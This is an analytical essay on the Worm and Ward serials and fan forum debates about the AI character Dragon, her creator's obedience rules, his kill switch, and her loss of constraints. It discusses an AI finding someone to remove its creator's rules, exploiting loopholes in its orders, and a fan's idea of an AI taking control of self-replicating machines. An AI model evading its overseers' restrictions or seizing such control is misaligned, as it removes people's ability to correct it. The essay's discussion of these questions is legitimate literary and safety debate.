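Dragon panicked, shut down every non-critical system and withdrew into maintenance loops. Defiant took control of her fleet. In 20.2, someone asks whether she is all right and is told that she is running diagnostics and wants to be careful, because contact with the Army is "a nightmare scenario".

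The systems she shut down included the Wardens' portal network and mission control, so the heroes lost much of their transport and coordination while attacking the most dangerous creature they knew of. They had depended on her for years. The wiki quotes a passage from *Worm* listing what the PRT would lose without her, including the Birdcage, its database, its special grenades and its foam dispensers. Nobody seems to have arranged a substitute for mission control, though Defiant could fly her ships.

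The shutdown was probably still the right decision. Dragon couldn't know at once how far the Army had got, and it might have taken more of her network every minute she stayed connected. The Simurgh seems to have counted on Dragon to make that sensible choice. She didn't need Ascalon or a virus like Teacher's, because Dragon took herself out of the fight once the Army touched the ship.

Dragon was active again soon enough to draw the Simurgh's attention away from the foremost capes in the Wardens' headquarters, and she later lost a machine trying to delay the Simurgh. By 20.a she was shielding Defiant's ship and firing on the Army with everything she had. The wiki records no lasting damage from the contact. The Simurgh may have expected Dragon back and needed only a short absence, but the Simurgh's passage in 19.z doesn't mention a return.

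### Comparing the three minds

Richter made Dragon his administrator and gave her a long list of prohibitions, but he never told her to become a superhero. She chose that after his death. She also disliked some of his rules and found someone who could change them. The Simurgh shows no such dissatisfaction. Wildbow compares her need to run the simulation to a living thing's need for food and water, and she never asks whether she ought to run it. She also keeps her drive to fight her creator. If that was Eidolon, she could have let the matter drop when he died, but she intends to make a replacement. The Machine Army constantly improves its equipment but shows no change in what the equipment is for.

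The comparison is loose, because the Simurgh is an alien creature whose wings grow back, and no programmer could open her code as Defiant opened Dragon's. Wildbow uses words such as "programmed" in the Simurgh's section, but mostly to describe what she does to people. Her drives may be closer to instincts than to instructions. Dragon is not an ordinary computer program either, since Richter made her with a power that came from the entities, and she later gained a power of her own.

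They also differ in how they multiply. Richter's ban on reproduction limited Dragon to one running copy, and the child systems she uses in *Ward* work under her. The Army produces many robots, though it is unclear whether each has its own mind or one mind runs them all. The Simurgh doesn't copy herself, but she planned to join with Titan Fortuna and subvert the Army's network so that her signal could spread through both. By 20.a, Defiant considers the Army to be effectively in her service. When he blasts pieces off the Simurgh, the robots go after the fragments, and Dragon has to fire into the dust to keep them away.

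Saint and Teacher both showed that an enemy could stop Dragon, and she can also stop herself when she thinks she has become a danger. Stopping the Simurgh takes luck and a great many people. In chapter 20.5, on Parahumans, Victoria thinks the heroes have a chance only because the Simurgh needs time to gain influence over anyone. In 20.a, the Simurgh is thirty seconds from reaching Titan Fortuna, and Defiant's weapon needs forty to recharge. He puts his ship in her way, and the Titan Dauntless saves him with a shield. Dauntless then uses Fortuna's foresight to help aim the second shot, which throws the Simurgh into the storm of Sleeper, another major threat, where she lies still. The Machine Army is still loose, and as Victoria travels over the dark city in 20.10, she thinks any light below would more likely belong to the machines than to people.

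## What readers have argued about Dragon's constraints

In the discussion thread for *Exploding Canon (Worm SI)* on Sufficient Velocity, a fan fiction forum, readers argued about whether Richter's rules make sense. "SI" stands for self-insert, a story whose narrator comes from our world and wakes up in the fictional one. The posts are undated and concern *Worm*, in which Dragon spends most of her time under the rules.

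### Whom does Dragon have to obey?

The dispute was about how Dragon could have helped Armsmaster if she has to obey the authorities. He was under house arrest after breaking the Endbringer Truce, an agreement that heroes and villains stop fighting each other when an Endbringer attacks.

One reader answered by treating the rule as a duty to follow the law. The reader argued that Dragon can't throw a truce-breaker into the Birdcage without a trial and conviction, because breaking the Truce is a crime. She could arrest Armsmaster on suspicion, but after some number of hours she would have to release him unless an officer charged him. The reader admitted that constitutional protections in *Worm* are weaker for parahumans. This is still the best case for the rule, because it holds Dragon to roughly the same standard as everyone else, and she can look the law up.

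Another participant, apparently the story's author, objected that some laws are never enforced, such as old ones requiring someone to walk in front of a car ringing a bell so as not to upset the horses. A police officer ignores these without thinking about it, but it's unclear whether Dragon could. The participant also asked whether she would have to obey an African warlord's laws if she set foot on his soil, and what would happen after a coup. She might refuse the new rulers' orders for ever, or only until "her internal metrics declare they're a legitimate government".

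*Worm* partly answers the question of whom Dragon must obey, since she expects that she would have to obey even a despot who had seized power. But she is imagining a despot who already governs. During a coup, two groups give orders, and she needs some way to tell which one she must obey. Richter may have written a test for this that readers never see. A list of recognised offices would have failed once Gold Morning destroyed those offices, and a test based on control of territory would have made her obey any warlord who held it.

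The same participant also thought Dragon's loopholes were too generous. She can't install spyware on people's computers, but she can use spyware that someone else has installed. A similar loophole might have let her help Armsmaster, though the participant found that a stretch. If Dragon can read her orders loosely enough to help a friend under house arrest, it's fair to ask why she couldn't do more for Canary, the singer she locked up against her own judgement.

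The participant argued that Wildbow needed the rule more than Richter did. Dragon is a "seed AI", a program that could keep improving itself, and a writer has to hold such a character back somehow. Obedience was only really necessary for Canary's scene, where it "absolves [Dragon] of all possible guilt". Fans would have been freer to criticise a human hero who felt guilty but carried out the sentence anyway. That is a fair point about Canary's scene, but the rule also makes Dragon more frightening, since a bad government could use her.

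### Could Richter trust his own wording?

A reader who programs as part of their job joked that Wildbow had "failed his AI classes". Richter could be very confident that Dragon contained his rules and, barring bugs, would follow them. But he couldn't know exactly what a good, ethical person is, so rules meant to describe one might backfire in unusual cases.

The apparent author, who had never programmed anything, thought this understated how serious bugs could be, and imagined Richter writing code that makes Dragon feel bad about killing. His tools confirm that the code is there and running, and when he talks to her about people dying, she is suitably bothered. But he has stored the feeling as an unsigned byte, a number from 0 to 255 that wraps around to 255 if it drops below 0. When Dragon actually kills someone, she feels so bad that the number wraps around and she becomes ecstatic. Richter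 has made a serial killer, and neither of his checks revealed the problem.

The programmer replied that there are established methods for dealing with bugs, and that the other side's example from games is a poor guide because game makers cut corners to save money. The programmer said the hard part is writing down what the program is supposed to do, which is "practically an art form" when the requirements involve concepts from the humanities.

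Most of what goes wrong in *Worm* supports the programmer, because it happens when Dragon's rules work. She takes Canary to the Birdcage because of the obedience rule, and after Richter's death nobody may loosen her restrictions because of the rule against tampering. The malfunctions come later, when Defiant starts cutting the rules out and she loses her speech. But the programmer's reply doesn't address one point from the thought experiment, which is that inspecting Dragon's code and talking to her were the obvious ways for Richter to become sure enough of her to relax the restrictions.

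A third reader brought up neural networks, which can rely on assumptions that no human overseer would understand. For example, a small patch that looks like gibberish can make an image-recognition system mistake one object for another. The programmer dismissed neural networks as a basis for strong AI, arguing that people think in statements while these networks work with numerical weights. That objection is weaker now, because today's most capable AI systems are neural networks that work largely in language. In a comic fan story from the series *Worm Crack One-Shots*, Richter is too lonely to know how conversation works, so he gives Dragon "some kind of 'large language model'" as her social interface, with unintended consequences.

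Around then, another reader complained that the debate was getting ridiculous and asked everyone to let the author get back to the story.

### Richter's caution and Saint's decision

If Richter couldn't trust his own wording, he had a good reason to want a kill switch. Ascalon, the switch he built, works even if nobody has defined goodness correctly. It would have stopped the ecstatic killer in the thought experiment as easily as a rebellious Dragon. Nobody in the thread drew this conclusion, but it is probably the best defence of Richter that their argument allows. It justifies the switch much better than it justifies the other restrictions, because a man who doubts his own wording should be wary of rules that only he can correct, especially when he lives on an island that Leviathan could sink.

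*Exploding Canon* itself imagines a different danger. Its narrator, who has read *Worm* and a great deal of fan fiction, notices that Dragon changes much less from one story to the next than most characters do. The narrator suspects that this is because an alien entity, which fans call Abaddon, planted her, and half expects to join her in "a sinister alien plot of humanitarian aid". If an entity wants Dragon in the world, the danger may come from that entity rather than from Dragon, whom Richter restricted.

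Other readers like Dragon because she isn't a menace. One commenter on chapter 19.z of *Ward*, on the Parahumans site, writes of *Worm*, "I love how the story does not care that Dragon is an AI", and is glad that Wildbow avoided the usual plot in which an AI can't exist without destroying humanity in some way. To a reader who feels this way, Richter's precautions are a cruelty to someone who never needed them, though Richter had to decide on them before Dragon existed. But several people in *Worm* care a great deal that Dragon is an AI. Richter crippled her for it and Saint killed her for it, and a reader can come away with this impression only because Wildbow never proves them right.

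Saint had no such excuse, since he had watched her work for years. Worm Wiki's *Interlude 26 (Donation Bonus 1)* summarises the chapter in which he uses Ascalon, which Wildbow posted on 25 July 2013. Dragon is coordinating an offensive against the Slaughterhouse Nine, a group of murderers. Saint, who is watching her, sees that she is tracking him down. He reminisces, then shuts her down, and his team takes over from her. His defenders can say that this was his last chance, because once she caught him, the only people willing to use the kill switch would have lost it. But he was also a thief who wanted to avoid arrest, and he acted while she was protecting other people from killers.

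The best point in Saint's favour comes from Wildbow, who noted in a Reddit comment cited by Worm Wiki that Saint contacted Lisette, a woman Scion might have listened to, "where Dragon wouldn't have". If Lisette had reached Scion in time, she could have asked him to leave, and Gold Morning might never have happened. The wiki concludes that Saint improved the world's odds.

This justification is odd, because Saint didn't kill Dragon so that someone could telephone Lisette, and Lisette didn't reach Scion in time. If his defenders want to count consequences he never intended, they also have to count the ones Tattletale blames him for in chapter 28.2 of *Worm*. She says that he put Dragon under pressure, which caused the trigger event that made Dragon stronger, and that he then cleared the way for Teacher to get at Dragon's code. A reader can accept this argument without believing that Dragon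 is good, or even that she is a person.

How serious his crime was depends partly on what survives when someone comes back from the dead. Two readers argued about this under chapter 20.a on Parahumans, although they were discussing *Ward*'s many resurrected humans and didn't mention Dragon. ATKill doubted that a clone with the original's memories would be the same person. Pizzasgood replied, "Being cloned back to life changes a person, but so does living," and argued that everyone who goes to sleep also wakes up different.

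Dragon would presumably side with Pizzasgood, since she treats restoring herself from a backup as a nuisance. If Pizzasgood is right, she lost some hours of memory and an expensive suit in Saint's early ambushes. If ATKill is right, each ambush killed someone, and a close copy took over her life. Ascalon is harder to excuse on either view, because Richter designed it to leave nothing to restore.

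### Whether *Ward* takes the question further

None of the 66 comments under 19.z or the 38 under 20.a mentions Richter, Ascalon or Saint, although Saint comes up in both chapters. The comments are undated, but two under 20.a refer to the coronavirus pandemic, so they were probably written in the last weeks of the serial, in spring 2020.

These readers mostly discuss Dragon as a woman in love. One calls her "more motherly than 90% of actual mothers" in *Ward*. Another is nearly in tears when Defiant calls her Mrs. Wallis. A third observes that Defiant had to strip away almost all his flesh to become more human. None of them wonders what is still in her code. This fits the view that *Ward* sets aside the question of constraint once Dragon is freer, but the evidence is weak because people who comment this late in a very long sequel have probably made up their minds about her, and these readers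 had just learned that the Simurgh was planning billions of years of torture.

A reader commenting under 19.z goes further than Dragon herself would and imagines her "diving into the belly of the beast", letting the Machine Army absorb her and then taking control of it from inside. Dragon worries about what the Army would do with her technology, but Richter would have worried at least as much about her controlling the Army. He wrote his bans to prevent something close to this, an AI in command of machines that spread and improve themselves. The reader proposes it as a way to save the world, and trusts Dragon's character so completely, without any rules, that the danger doesn't come up.

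The reader ATKill complained that *Ward* resolves too many of its problems offscreen, writing that "we dont see it happening so it doesnt feel like it happened". ATKill's example was the fight against Teacher between the two serials. Another reader, Admiral Matt, pointed out that the text does describe Tattletale's team, the Undersiders, breaking up Teacher's power base, after which he escaped and rebuilt it. ATKill's complaint applies well to Dragon's freedom. When she reappears in *Ward*, she is making her own decisions, but readers never see her discover which rules are gone.

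Admiral Matt's description of *Ward* as a novel about recovery and acceptance could also serve as a defence here. Such a novel can reasonably begin after Dragon's constraints have been removed. Her uncertainty about how to stand in a lobby full of tired people would then be part of the subject, because she has to work out how to behave without a cover story or a rule. The defence is weaker when the plot depends on whether a rule still exists, as it does when she prepares to wipe herself.

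One reader commenting under 20.a asked how a plan that depends on dreaming could work in practice for Dragon. Another defended the plan on moral grounds, arguing that the capes are not committing suicide but are like soldiers who choose to die for civilians, and that "they all agreed that they should do that". This defence depends on the capes having a choice. If the rule about human lives still binds Dragon, she isn't a volunteer in the sense the argument requires. Neither commenter raises this possibility, though *Worm* had given them good reason to.

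The commenters under 19.z argue about the Simurgh's inability to escape her purpose, rather than Dragon's constraints. "Sadly Ziz is too bound to her initial programming", one writes, using the fans' nickname for her, and adds that "she could have been a good girl". Another, perhaps joking, calls her the greatest hero in the story because she fights for the continued survival of mankind. Someone replies that a dignified death would be better than being "saved" by such a hero.

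These readers reach the same problem as the Sufficient Velocity programmer, but they start from the Simurgh. She would meet the reasonable-sounding requirement of keeping humanity alive for billions of years, while leaving out nearly everything that makes people want to live. She took no instructions from a human programmer, so her case can't show that Richter's wording was bad. It is still the closest these readers come to the old question about rules, although no one in *Ward* can reprogram her.
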